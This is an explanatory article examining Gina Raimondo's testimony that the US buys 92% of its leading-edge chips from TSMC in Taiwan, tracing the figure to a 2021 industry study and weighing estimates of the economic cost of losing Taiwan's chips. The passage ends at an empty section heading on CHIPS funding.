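# Gina Raimondo's testimony on US dependence on Taiwan for leading-edge chips

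## What Raimondo said, and where she said it

Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce from 2021 to 2025, told a House of Representatives hearing on 8 May 2024 that the country was buying 92% of its leading-edge chips "from TSMC in Taiwan", referring to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. A member had just asked her what would happen if China invaded Taiwan and seized TSMC. She answered that the effect on the American economy "would be absolutely devastating", according to the Reuters reporter David Shepardson. She declined to discuss whether or how an invasion might happen. Writers often attribute other phrases about Taiwan to this testimony, but she said some of them on television or at a conference.

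### The chips, the company and the law

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries electronic circuits. Logic chips, or processors, perform computations, while memory chips store data. Factories called fabs build the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. A modern fab costs so much that many firms design chips without owning one and pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them. TSMC is the largest foundry in the world, and its customers include Apple and Nvidia.

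Manufacturers name each generation of their production process, called a process node, after a length in nanometres, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once described a real feature on the chip and is now only a label, but a lower number still means a newer process that packs circuits more densely. A leading-edge chip is a logic chip made on the newest nodes. The cutoff for "newest" isn't fixed and moves as the industry advances. The industry study behind the 92% figure used a cutoff of below 10 nm. By the spring of 2024, TSMC was planning to make 2 nm chips in Arizona.

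Most of the chips in a car or a washing machine are far from the leading edge. Much military equipment also uses older designs, and Raimondo told senators in October 2023 that much of the defence industry, perhaps most of it, needs them. Her 92% figure therefore applies only to leading-edge chips, an important class, and not to American chip purchases as a whole.

In the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, or CHIPS Act, Congress approved $52.7 billion in subsidies for chip research and manufacturing and authorized $75 billion in government loans. Raimondo's Commerce Department received $50 billion of the subsidies. Her prepared statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHIPS and Science Implementation and Oversight* (2025), the transcript of an October 2023 hearing, divides that sum into $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research and development. Companies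 that build fabs can also claim a 25% tax credit, which the Treasury administers.

Raimondo campaigned for the act before it passed and then ran its grant programme, which made one of its largest awards to TSMC. In April 2024, a month before the House hearing, she announced a preliminary grant of $6.6 billion to the company's American unit and up to $5 billion in loans. TSMC agreed to raise its planned investment in Arizona to $65 billion and to add a third fab there. So when she described the country's reliance on TSMC, she was also defending a programme that was paying TSMC to reduce it. Her role doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how she used it.

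### The statements in date order

| Date | Setting | What she said |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April 2021 | Senate Appropriations, testimony | US entirely reliant on China and Taiwan for semiconductors (reporter's paraphrase) |
| 27 April 2022 | Senate Commerce, oral answer | The chip shortage is "a national emergency"; no percentage |
| 20 July 2022 | CNBC interview | US buys 90% of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan (reporter's paraphrase) |
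| July 2022 | Aspen Security Forum, by video link | Dependence on Taiwan is "untenable and unsafe" |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Appropriations, prepared statement | Reliance on China; no 92% figure |
| 19 September 2023 | House Science, oral answers | "We buy all of those chips"; no percentage for Taiwan |
| 4 October 2023 | Senate Commerce, prepared statement | No mention of Taiwan; no 92% figure |
| 8 May 2024 | House Appropriations, oral answer | US buys 92% of its leading-edge chips "from TSMC in Taiwan" |
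| 15 May 2024 | Senate Appropriations, prepared statement | No 92% figure |
| Between April 2024 and January 2025 | CNBC interview with Jim Cramer | More than 90% of US "graphics chips" come from Taiwan; "untenable" and "unsafe" again |

The earliest version of the claim is also the least precise. Transport Topics' *US Faces Security Crisis on Chips, Raimondo Says*, which covers a 2021 hearing on President Biden's infrastructure plan, reports that she told senators the country relied entirely on China and Taiwan for semiconductors. That cannot be literally true, because the same article puts the American share of world semiconductor manufacturing at 12%. The sentence is a paraphrase, so the exaggeration may be the reporter's. Her quoted words are milder. She called the lack of production "a national security risk and an economic security risk".

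A year later the worry was still the general shortage that had followed the pandemic. In *Department of Commerce Fiscal Year 2023 Budget Priorities* (2022), a published Senate Commerce Committee exchange, Senator Maria Cantwell asked what the country needed to do about chip supply after Russia's attack on Ukraine. Raimondo replied that the average industry using chips had fewer than five days of inventory, and that Germany, Singapore, Spain, France and China were all courting American chipmakers. She warned that companies would build their next fabs abroad. Neither of them mentioned Taiwan.

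Taiwan became central to Raimondo's remarks in July 2022, as the CHIPS bill neared its decisive votes. On 20 July she told CNBC in a television interview that losing access to Taiwan's chips would cause a recession. The write-up carried by NBC Washington also attributes to her the claim that the United States bought 90% of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan. This is the first percentage in the record, but it is again a paraphrase, so she may have said "about 90%" or "more than 90%".

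### "Untenable and unsafe"

In the same month, Raimondo said, "Our dependence on Taiwan for chips is untenable and unsafe." Bloomberg's *U.S. Dependence on Taiwan Chips Is ‘Untenable,’ Commerce Secretary Says* (2022) places the remark at the Aspen Security Forum, an annual gathering of officials, diplomats and executives in Colorado. This is the phrase most often misplaced. It sounds like testimony, and people quote it as such. She spoke to the forum by video from Washington, which may have added to the confusion. She was urging Congress to pass a bill, but no committee had called her to testify.

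Raimondo used the words again in a later CNBC interview, telling the presenter Jim Cramer that the situation was "untenable" and "unsafe", according to an account carried by NBC Miami. The account gives the day only as a Thursday. It lists TSMC among the recipients of CHIPS money, so the interview took place no earlier than TSMC's award in April 2024. Raimondo also refers to Biden as her boss, so it took place before he left office in January 2025. The second use therefore came at least 20 months after the first, and it was also outside Congress.

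In the Cramer interview, Raimondo is reported as saying that Taiwan makes more than 90% of America's "graphics chips", which the article describes as vital for phones, cars and military equipment. That description fits advanced chips in general much better than graphics chips, a narrower category of processors first built to draw images and now used heavily for artificial intelligence. Either she or the writer probably used the wrong name, so the interview is not a reliable source for her figure on leading-edge chips.

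### Which hearings contain the 92%

Raimondo's use of the figure is documented at only one hearing, on 8 May 2024. The House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2024) lists the hearing as covering the Commerce Department's budget request for fiscal 2025, with Raimondo as the witness. The wording comes from press reports, which agree. Data Center Dynamics' *Hypothetical seizure of TSMC by China would be absolutely devastating* gives the same sentence as Reuters, including "from TSMC in Taiwan". It also includes a follow-up question from Representative Jake Ellzey that is missing from the Reuters story, which suggests that Data Center Dynamics did more than copy Reuters.

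Raimondo had given a different answer to nearly the same question less than eight months earlier, at a House science committee hearing on 19 September 2023. According to the official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Chips on the Table* (2024), Representative Rich McCormick observed that China says it will take Taiwan and asked, "If they do, what then?" Raimondo refused to discuss hypotheticals, as she would again in May, but then said that the United States was vulnerable. "We buy all of those chips", she said, referring to leading-edge chips and those for artificial intelligence, and "none of them are made in America right now".

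Raimondo's answer could mean that the United States buys all its leading-edge chips from Taiwan, since McCormick had asked about Taiwan. It could equally mean that the country buys all of them abroad, from Taiwan and elsewhere, which would be compatible with a Taiwanese share of 92%. In more than two hours of questions and answers, Raimondo said "Taiwan" once, in a list of places to which chip companies had moved in search of cheap labour. At another point she mentioned large customers who felt exposed when they bought all their chips from, "say, one country in Asia". She didn't mention 92% or 90% in her oral testimony that day.

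Two weeks later, on 4 October 2023, she appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. She did not give the figure in her opening remarks or in her answers to the first sixteen senators, even though one of them, Marsha Blackburn, brought up Taiwan's chips. Blackburn asked whether Raimondo had visited Taiwan, and Raimondo said she had not and had had no reason to go. Blackburn pointed out that Taiwan was "a primary supplier of a lot of chips" and asked whether Raimondo considered it a country. Raimondo restated the administration's policy.

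Cantwell, who chaired the hearing, said in her opening statement that the United States makes only 12% of the world's semiconductors, down from 30% in the 1990s. That figure covers chips of every kind and concerns where they are made. Raimondo's 92% covers only the most advanced chips and, as she worded it, concerns what Americans buy. Cantwell's figure is close to a capacity share, which is the part of the world's ability to make a class of chips that is located in one place. Raimondo's is a purchase share, the part of one country's purchases that comes from one place. The two measures can differ widely and are easy to confuse in conversation.

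Raimondo testified on other occasions too, including an appearance before Senate appropriators to present the department's budget for fiscal 2024, which the Alliance for American Manufacturing describes in *We Can’t Take Our Foot Off the Gas*. She may well have used the 92% figure before Congress more than once, but so far only one date is known, which isn't enough to say that she "repeatedly testified" to it.

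### Oral answers and prepared statements

A witness before Congress usually files a written statement with the committee, then answers whatever questions the members ask aloud. Officials can check every number in the statement beforehand. The statement and the answers appear in the same official volume, so a quotation from "Raimondo's testimony" may come from either.

Raimondo gave the 92% figure in oral testimony, not in her prepared statements of 16 May 2023, 4 October 2023 and 15 May 2024. The last of these was filed for a hearing only a week after she had used the figure in the House. The omission is perhaps most surprising in the May 2023 statement, because she delivered it at a hearing on competition with China, where she might have been most expected to write about Taiwan's fabs. The reliance she described in it was on China. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *A Review of the President’s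 Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2024) records that she appeared at that hearing with the Secretaries of Defense and State.

The department chose its words more carefully in the October 2023 statement. The text runs to about five pages and gives many figures, including more than 500 statements of interest from companies in 42 states, over 100 applications and 150 new employees. It is much vaguer about dependence, mentioning "chokepoint risks flowing from geographic concentration" without saying where the concentration is. It uses the word "devastating" for the supply shortages of the pandemic, not for dependence on Taiwan. It also says explicitly that the department is not aiming for self-sufficiency.

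Because of the omission, the 92% figure reached Congress without the source, year and definition of "leading edge" that a written statement might have supplied. The omission doesn't show that the department doubted the figure. The October hearing was about how the money was being spent, and a progress report doesn't much need a figure for dependence. Diplomatic caution about naming Taiwan in an official text could explain the omission equally well.

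## Where the 92 percent figure comes from and what it measures

The 92 percent figure comes from an April 2021 industry study, though Raimondo did not give its source, year or definition. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) wrote the study for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of American chipmakers. They placed "all of the world's most advanced semiconductor manufacturing capacity", meaning nodes below 10 nm, "in South Korea (8%) and Taiwan (92%)". The figure is Taiwan's share of worldwide capacity and does not measure where any one country buys its chips.

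### The count behind the number

BCG calculated the shares from a database of the world's fabs kept by SEMI, a trade association for the chip industry's suppliers. In outline, BCG took the number of wafers each fab can process in a month, converted the different wafer sizes to a common standard, and added up the totals by node and country. The data are for 2019, although the 2021 report uses the word "currently".

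A share of wafers can differ from a share of chips or of money. Varas and colleagues note that one wafer may hold about a hundred large processors or hundreds of thousands of small, simple chips. The leading-edge class, nodes below 10 nm, made up only 2% of the world's chip capacity in 2019. Taiwan had 20% of capacity across all types of chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) had an interest in the result. Its members account for 98% of the American chip industry by revenue, and it was asking Washington for subsidies that some of them would receive. Varas and colleagues recommend a $50 billion incentive programme, the same sum that Congress later gave the Commerce Department. The study's two-page summary, SIA and Boston Consulting Group's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), calls near the top for "government incentives to boost domestic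 chip production". But Varas and colleagues argue firmly against trying to make every chip at home, which they expected to cost the United States more than $1 trillion over ten years. They also took their capacity data from a database that other people use. SIA's lobbying is more a reason to ask why it publicised this number, out of the dozens in the study, than a reason to doubt the count.

### From the study to the testimony

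Neither Raimondo nor her department appears to have credited the 92% to the study, so the link is inferred from the matching number. The figure could plausibly have reached the Commerce Department through a review of American supply chains that President Biden ordered in February 2021. The department asked for comments on semiconductors, and on 5 April the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) sent it the new study with written comments that repeated the 92% and 8%, specified logic chips below 10 nm, and again asked for incentives.

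The White House published the review in June. Raimondo's department had done the semiconductor analysis, and she was to present it at the White House that day, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina M. Raimondo Statement*. The review includes the 92% figure, which a summary by the law firm King & Spalding gives as the world economy's dependence on Taiwan for leading-edge chip production. Raimondo could easily have learned the number from this work without reading the industry study.

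A later document from her department makes her use of the figure harder to understand. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *A Strategy for the CHIPS for America Fund* (2022) puts "over two-thirds" of the most advanced chips in Taiwan, based on the department's analysis of SEMI data. The neighbouring endnote cites the 2021 study for other figures, so the department knew the study and still chose a different number for Taiwan. It published the strategy on 6 September 2022, 20 months before Raimondo gave the House the 92% figure.

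### How the wording changed

By June 2021, the 92% capacity figure was already being cited as a share of production. The difference is small when fabs are busy, because they then produce close to their capacity. Sources also differ on whose share it is. King & Spalding's summary of the review attributes the 92% to Taiwan, but the Taipei Times (2022), citing "industry estimates", credited TSMC alone with more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

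For 2019, the 92 percent share describes Taiwan and TSMC almost equally well. Varas and colleagues name only three companies that could make logic chips at 10 nm or below: TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. TSMC is the only Taiwanese company of the three, so it must have owned nearly all of Taiwan's leading-edge capacity. The distinction becomes important once TSMC makes such chips abroad, because its chips may then come from outside Taiwan. Raimondo avoided the ambiguity by naming both the company and the place.

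Members of Congress cited the figures differently. In April 2022, a senator put Taiwan's share at 63% and Asia's at 92%. For chips below 10 nm, 92% is too low for Asia, because the study put all of that capacity there. The 63% may be Taiwan's share of the foundry business, which includes older chips.

The 2021 study measured shares of world manufacturing capacity, but Raimondo's statements of July 2022 and May 2024 were both about what Americans buy. This was the largest change in how the figure was used. Nothing in the study directly supports her statements, because Taiwan's share of world capacity doesn't determine its share of American purchases.

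### Capacity and purchases

Suppose the world can make 100 leading-edge wafers a month, 92 in Taiwan and 8 in South Korea, and American buyers take 40. Taiwan's share of capacity is 92%, but its share of American purchases depends on where those 40 wafers come from. If the Americans buy all 8 Korean wafers, they need 32 from Taiwan, which is 80% of their purchases. If they buy none from South Korea, all 40 come from Taiwan, which is 100%.

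If a country buys *b* wafers out of the 100 and South Korea can make *k*, then Taiwan must supply at least (*b* − *k*)/*b* of what the country buys, as long as *b* is larger than *k*. A country that wants eight or fewer wafers could avoid Taiwan entirely. The range of possible Taiwanese shares narrows as the buyer gets bigger, until a country that buys all 100 gets exactly 92% of them from Taiwan.

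The US share of world chip sales depends on what counts as an American purchase. Varas and colleagues divide up sales in three ways and don't treat any of them as the correct one. In 2019, the United States accounted for 33% of sales by the headquarters of the company that makes the finished device, 25% by the location of the people and businesses that buy the devices, and less than 20% by the place where manufacturers put the chips into devices. Raimondo's "we buy" could mean either of the first two, but it fits the third badly, since most Americans buy chips inside finished products.

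All three shares cover chips of every kind. If they are roughly right for leading-edge chips too, the formula gives Taiwan at least 76% of American purchases under the first definition, 68% under the second and 58% under the third. So the United States almost certainly got most of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan in 2019, though the exact share could have been well above or below 92%.

### What trade data miss

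Customs records are a poor measure of US dependence on Taiwanese chips because they record the goods that cross a border but not the chips inside them. Varas and colleagues trace a typical phone processor. An American firm designs it, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, a company in Malaysia packages it, and an assembler in China builds it into a phone for an American customer. The import statistics list a phone from China, and the Taiwanese chip does not appear as a chip import.

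*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, puts direct US chip imports at $40 billion and estimates that about another $50 billion of net imports arrives inside other goods. The estimate is rough, since AEI assumes that countries use chips roughly in proportion to their GDP. It also covers all chips, old and new, from every country. Still, it suggests that a purchase share based only on direct imports would miss more than half of what the country buys.

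Staff at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, have studied exposure to Taiwan, but their published results don't give the share of America's leading-edge chips that comes from there. In November 2023, Lin Jones and colleagues estimated how a major disruption of the chip trade with Taiwan would affect American prices. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gives their result as a 59% rise for logic chips (ITIF 2025). Jones and Krulikowski (2024) report that Taiwan's semiconductor imports and exports together grew from 22.9% of its GDP in 2018 to 36.4% in 2022.

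### Intel and the 10 nm line

The cutoff also lowers the US share, because it falls just below Intel's best process of the time. Node names are not comparable between companies. Intel's "10 nm" process packed transistors about as densely as TSMC's "7 nm" process, and in July 2021, three months after the study appeared, Intel renamed an improved version "Intel 7". Counting by name therefore includes TSMC's process in the leading edge but excludes its closest American equivalent.

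Varas and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about the cutoff for advanced nodes. They define them as "10 nanometers or below" when listing Intel among the three companies that have them, but the 92% figure covers only nodes below 10 nm. Intel's 10 nm lines therefore belong to the next class, logic chips from 10 to 22 nm, in which the United States had 43% of world capacity.

This choice could change the result substantially because the leading-edge class was so small. Chips below 10 nm made up 2% of world chip capacity, compared with 8% for the 10–22 nm class, including about 3.4% in the American part alone. The published shares don't separate Intel's 10 nm process from its older ones. But if it accounted for only a tenth of that American capacity, counting it as leading-edge would cut Taiwan's share from 92% to roughly 80% and raise the American share from zero to about 15%. The figures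 are rounded, so this is only an illustration.

### Taiwan's share in 2022

In May 2024, the same month as Raimondo's testimony, BCG and SIA published a new count in *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024). It put Taiwan's share of logic capacity below 10 nm at 69% in 2022 and South Korea's at 31%. The United States still had none. Raj Varadarajan is the only author the two studies share, but the two organisations, the cutoff and the main data supplier are the same. The 69% figure fits the Commerce Department's "over two-thirds", which is not surprising, because the paper lists the department among its sources for the table.

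The table compares 2022 with a forecast for 2032, so it doesn't explain why Taiwan's share fell so far between 2019 and 2022. The simplest explanation is that Samsung expanded from a very small base, but it would have had to expand remarkably quickly. If Taiwan's capacity only doubled in those three years, South Korea's must have grown about tenfold to reach a 31% share.

A change in classification may have contributed. Samsung also had an 8 nm process, developed from its 10 nm one. Varas and colleagues sometimes describe the leading edge as 7 nm and below, which would exclude the 8 nm process. If the later count included it, some of South Korea's gain came from reclassification rather than added capacity, and the 92% was already too high in 2019 for a cutoff of 10 nm. If Samsung's growth explains the whole change, the 92% was right at first and then went out of date. In either case, it did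 not describe world capacity in 2022 or 2024.

Raimondo may have spoken before the new study came out, so it would be unfair to fault her for missing it. It would be fairer to fault her for missing the "over two-thirds" figure, which came from her own department and had been public since 2022.

Readers can also infer much less about American purchases from the newer shares. The table below shows the earlier formula's results for both years, assuming that every fab runs at full capacity and that the 2019 sales shares also hold for leading-edge chips in 2022.

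| Buyer's share of world purchases | Least that must come from Taiwan, 2019 capacity | Least that must come from Taiwan, 2022 capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the example above) | 80% | 22.5% |
| 33% (US, by device maker's headquarters) | 76% | 6% |
| 25% (US, by end user) | 68% | 0% |
| 19% (US, by place of assembly) | 58% | 0% |

Taiwan's maximum possible share is 100% in every row. By 2022, South Korea had enough capacity to meet nearly all American demand, but it almost certainly did not do so. Large American designers such as Apple and Nvidia were customers of TSMC, and Samsung needed part of its capacity for its own products. Taiwan's share of American purchases was therefore probably higher than its 69% share of world capacity, and Raimondo's 92% might have been about right. Confirming this would require evidence of what American companies ordered, which neither study provides.

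### Figures since the testimony

In February 2025, ITIF still used the old figure of 92% for Taiwan's share of world capacity for the most complex logic chips, and added that the American share was zero in 2022. In the BCG and SIA count for 2022, the American share is also zero, but Taiwan's is 69%.

Other recent figures above 90% refer to a different class of chip. The German broadcaster DW says TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence. This is consistent with Taiwan having 69% of capacity below 10 nm, because AI chips are only part of what those fabs make. DW also puts Taiwan's share of the world's semiconductor output at nearly two-thirds, compared with ITIF's 18%. The higher figure probably covers only foundries and leaves out companies that make their own chips.

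The meaning of "leading edge" has also changed. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in volume in 2018, so a cutoff of 10 nm now includes processes several generations old. Varadarajan and colleagues expect the term to mean nodes below 3 nm by 2030. At a stricter cutoff, Taiwan's share is probably higher than 69%, because fewer companies can make the newest chips. The claim that Taiwan today makes over 90% of the most advanced chips may well be right about the newest nodes, but the 2021 study is not evidence for it.

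## What losing Taiwan's chips would mean

Raimondo gave the 92% figure when a congressman asked how bad a Chinese takeover of TSMC would be. According to the official transcript, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations for 2025*, Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, first told her that about a third of the world's commerce passes through the South China Sea. He then asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan, closed that sea to American commerce and took over the company.

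Reuters reported that Raimondo said the invasion and seizure would be "absolutely devastating" to the American economy. In the transcript, she doesn't mention the economy, and her answer also covers the closure of a shipping route that carries far more than chips. When Ellzey asked, "How devastating?", she declined to speculate about an invasion and gave the 92% figure for US dependence on Taiwan. She didn't estimate lost output.

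Ellzey suggested that Americans bought from TSMC because it was "two generations ahead" of anything the United States could build. Raimondo said "No", but acknowledged that TSMC was "vastly ahead" of anything the country was doing. Data Center Dynamics took the "No" as a denial, but she may have meant that two generations understated the gap. Or she may have been objecting to the claim about what the United States could build, since she turned at once to TSMC's plans to make 2 nm and 3 nm chips in Arizona.

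In July 2022, Raimondo warned on CNBC that if the United States lost access to "the chips currently being made in Taiwan", the result would be "a deep and immediate recession", according to NBC Washington. Her scenario assumes the loss of all of Taiwan's chips, not just the leading-edge ones, but no war or closed shipping lanes.

She also predicted "an inability to protect ourselves by making military equipment", which goes too far. Losing Taiwan's chips would probably delay much military production but not end it. The engineers Wong and Plummer, in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, describe a military that buys chips from many places. Its most secure chips come from certified American suppliers, and companies in the United States, Europe and Japan make the chips that withstand radiation. But the Pentagon also buys ordinary commercial chips from Taiwan, and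 Taiwanese foundries make at least some of the programmable chips it uses. A Javelin anti-tank missile needs more than 250 chips, and one missing part can hold up the whole weapon.

### Seizure, destruction and blockade

Officials still conflate different ways of losing Taiwan's chips. In January 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned a blockade of Taiwan and the destruction of its fabs in the same sentence, and said the result would be "an economic apocalypse". The world might lose months of chip production in a blockade and years of it if the fabs were destroyed. If China seized the fabs, the effect would also depend on whether it could run them.

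Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* in 2022 that an invasion would leave the fabs inoperable. He said they need a "real-time connection with the outside world" for chemicals, materials, spare parts and software diagnosis (van Gerven, *TSMC chairman*). An army that seized the fabs would not control the foreign companies that keep them working.

The hardest supplier to replace is ASML, a Dutch company that alone makes complete extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the finest circuit patterns. Sanctions already bar it from shipping them to China. Each machine costs more than €200 million and needs a large team of specialists, who would be unlikely to stay through an invasion, according to Evertiq's *ASML*. On 21 May 2024, less than two weeks after Raimondo's testimony, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines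 If China Invades Taiwan* reported that ASML and TSMC could switch the machines off. ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could do so remotely.

Wccftech's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines* notes that the report relies on unnamed sources and that neither company commented. TSMC also has an interest in persuading Beijing that its fabs are not worth capturing. Still, Liu's argument doesn't depend on a remote switch, because a fab that can't get chemicals or spare parts will stop anyway.

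Liu's argument is weaker for Taiwan's older fabs, which don't use EUV machines. China has many similar fabs, so its engineers could perhaps restart some of Taiwan's. Liu was also describing a takeover by force. If Taiwan gave in under pressure, and its engineers kept working and its suppliers kept delivering, production might continue under Chinese control. Foreign governments would then have to decide whether to allow those deliveries. Bloomberg Economics (2026), the research arm of the news company, suggests that Washington might extend its export controls to the island. In that case, China could get leading-edge chips only until the imported parts ran out.

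If the fabs were destroyed, everyone would lose supply, including China. Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage may be unavoidable in a war because many military targets in Taiwan are close to economic ones. Cyberattacks or cut cables could also stop production without a direct hit. Some American military academics have proposed that Taiwan destroy its own fabs to make itself a less attractive target.

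A shutdown caused by a power failure might last weeks or months, but replacing a destroyed fab takes years. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and expected high-volume production there by the first half of 2025. China would gain no chips if Taiwan's fabs were destroyed, but it might catch up somewhat with its rivals, because they would lose their best foundry while China kept its own.

A blockade could leave the fabs intact, but it would stop materials from reaching them and chips from leaving. China could begin with a milder step. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) describes a range from a customs quarantine to a full blockade and then war. Under an inspection regime, China might stop some ships and let others pass, perhaps including those bound for its own ports. A full blockade would deprive its own factories of Taiwanese chips.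 In 2022, China and Hong Kong together took 58% of Taiwan's chip exports, according to Jones and Krulikowski.

Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a full blockade. Once the blockade ended, idle fabs could need months to resume exports. However, a confidential 2022 industry study found that many of the largest American technology companies could operate for several months on their stocks, so a short blockade might do them limited damage. Smaller firms could run out much sooner.

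### How large the losses might be

The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned that study from the consultancy McKinsey, with encouragement from Biden administration officials. It became public only when Mickle described it in the New York Times in February 2026, in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The study estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce American output by 11%. Another estimate from 2022, Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, considers a blockade and measures the business at risk rather than lost GDP.

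| Source | Event | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China, first year | 6.6% of GDP | 9.6% of GDP ($10.6 trillion) |
| Bloomberg Economics | Year-long blockade | 3.2% of GDP | 5.3% of GDP |
| Mickle, on the McKinsey study | Loss of Taiwan's chips | 11% of output ($2.5 trillion) | Not reported |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Not estimated | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk |

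Bloomberg Economics estimates that without Taiwan, the world would lose 62% of its most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones, based on 2024 capacity. Its analysts assume that production falls in proportion to chip supply, because a factory can't finish a phone or a car without every essential part. In their blockade scenario, output of advanced electronics therefore falls by 60% and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. They then add the effects on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to carmakers, and the effects of tariffs and falling markets.

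The published results don't separate these causes, but the inputs allow a rough estimate. Industries that directly use chips produce 5.3% of world output, which happens to equal the total loss in the blockade. If their production falls by 30% to 60%, the direct loss is 1.6% to 3.2% of world output. The rest of the total loss comes from knock-on effects, tariffs and finance. Bloomberg Economics attributes most of the blockade's cost to chips, presumably counting suppliers' losses as well.

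The war scenario adds disruptions unrelated to Taiwan's fabs. Trade between the United States and China stops, American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other, and the fighting disrupts ports across East Asia. China also stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32% of the world's capacity for older types. The American loss roughly doubles, from 3.2% to 6.6%. On these assumptions, Taiwan's chips account for less than half of the American loss in a war. Ellzey's question was much closer to a war than to a loss of chips alone.

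The McKinsey figure is hard to reconcile with these results because it puts the American loss from missing chips above Bloomberg Economics' estimate of the American loss from an entire war. McKinsey may have assumed that more production would stop completely. Bloomberg Economics says the world's loss in a war would exceed 15% if every industry dependent on chips shut down. But the McKinsey study is still unpublished, and the association that paid for it was seeking subsidies at the time, so its 11% deserves less weight than an estimate whose assumptions anyone can examine.

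Rhodium Group's total has three main parts. Companies that use Taiwanese chips could lose $1.6 trillion in annual revenue, which is about two thirds of the total. About $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade would be at risk, and a shortage of trade finance could disrupt more than $270 billion of trade with China. The $1.6 trillion can't be compared directly with Bloomberg's percentages, because revenue includes the cost of parts bought from other firms and is therefore larger than a company's contribution to GDP. But Rhodium leaves out war, sanctions and most knock-on effects, and regards its total as a minimum.

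According to an older industry estimate reported by the Taipei Times, a year without Taiwanese chips would cost electronics makers up to $500 billion in revenue, compared with $42 billion for Taiwan's chipmakers. During the 2021 chip shortage, passenger car production fell by about 13% in Europe and nearly 20% in Germany, even though Taiwan's fabs were still running.

The US International Trade Commission staff's estimate of a 59% rise in logic chip prices is useful for gauging a disruption in which chips remain on sale, but it is little help in gauging a complete cutoff, when some buyers could not get the chips they needed at any price.

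Several estimates of the cost of a war come out near $10 trillion, which makes them look more certain than they are. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a research organisation, also puts a full-scale conflict at $10 trillion, but a blockade at only $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. Bloomberg's 5.3% for a blockade is nearly $6 trillion, more than twice as much. Sanctions could be costly even without a chip shortage. Full sanctions on China by the Group of Seven rich democracies would cost the world economy $3 trillion, according to an estimate by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group that Mark Magnier reports in the South China Morning Post.

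Raimondo's prediction of a recession is plausible under any of these estimates, but how deep it would be depends on which one is right. According to Mickle, an 11% fall would be about twice the size of the fall in the 2008 recession. The 3.2% estimate for a blockade is much smaller. If Bloomberg Economics measures that loss against the growth that would otherwise have occurred, as such models usually do, actual output would shrink by less than 3.2%.

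The word "immediate" describes the effect on financial markets better than the effect on factories. *Scared Strait*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, predicts that markets would react first and the rest of the economy more slowly. The market reaction could still hurt Americans quickly, because so much of the stock market's value now depends on companies that buy TSMC's chips.

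### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

Ellzey told Raimondo that TSMC made it "essential" for the United States to defend Taiwan and the South China Sea until the Arizona fabs were ready. "I would agree, yes", she said. Their exchange reflects the first half of the "silicon shield" argument, which holds that the world's need for Taiwan's chips gives America a reason to protect Taiwan and China a reason not to attack it.

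The economic estimates give the Chinese half some support. China loses more than the United States in both of Bloomberg's scenarios, and the McKinsey study put China's loss at 16%. In January 2024, four months before the hearing, Bloomberg Economics argued that a cost of about $10 trillion gave every side a strong incentive to avoid war. In *TSMC chairman says "nobody can control TSMC by force"*, Thubron quotes Liu making a similar point about China's need for TSMC: "If they need us, it's not a bad thing."

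At a classified White House briefing in 2021, American chip executives doubted that President Xi Jinping would take Taiwan at such a cost to China's economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told them they "may want to reconsider". Russia had shown that a government would seize territory even when it expected economic harm. One example doesn't prove that Xi would do the same, but it makes economic cost an unreliable protection for Taiwan.

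Bloomberg Economics also sees Beijing's motives as mostly non-economic. The Communist Party has tied its legitimacy to unification, and a Taiwanese move towards formal independence could provoke an attack despite the risks. Bloomberg Economics sees fear of a failed invasion as the main restraint on Beijing. Chips could add to the temptation to invade. In May 2022, Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese think tank, said that China must "seize TSMC" if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Liu's warning about inoperable fabs directly counters that idea, though he had an interest in giving it.

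Taiwan's chips give the United States a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker one to fight once a war has begun, because the fighting could stop production. In Bloomberg's costliest scenario, American forces intervene. A president worried mainly about chips might prefer to press Taiwan for concessions. According to the Taipei Times, Liu told CNN that in a war "probably the chip is not the most important thing we should worry about", and pointed instead to the destruction of the international order.

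Ellzey's phrase "until then" is troubling for Taiwan because, if chips are the reason to defend the island, that reason weakens as production moves to Arizona. Raimondo agreed with him without addressing this. One reply is that the American commitment is much older than TSMC's lead and rested for decades on democracy and on containing China. Taiwan has also kept some protection through an unofficial government rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced technology on the island first.

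## How dependence was used to argue for CHIPS funding

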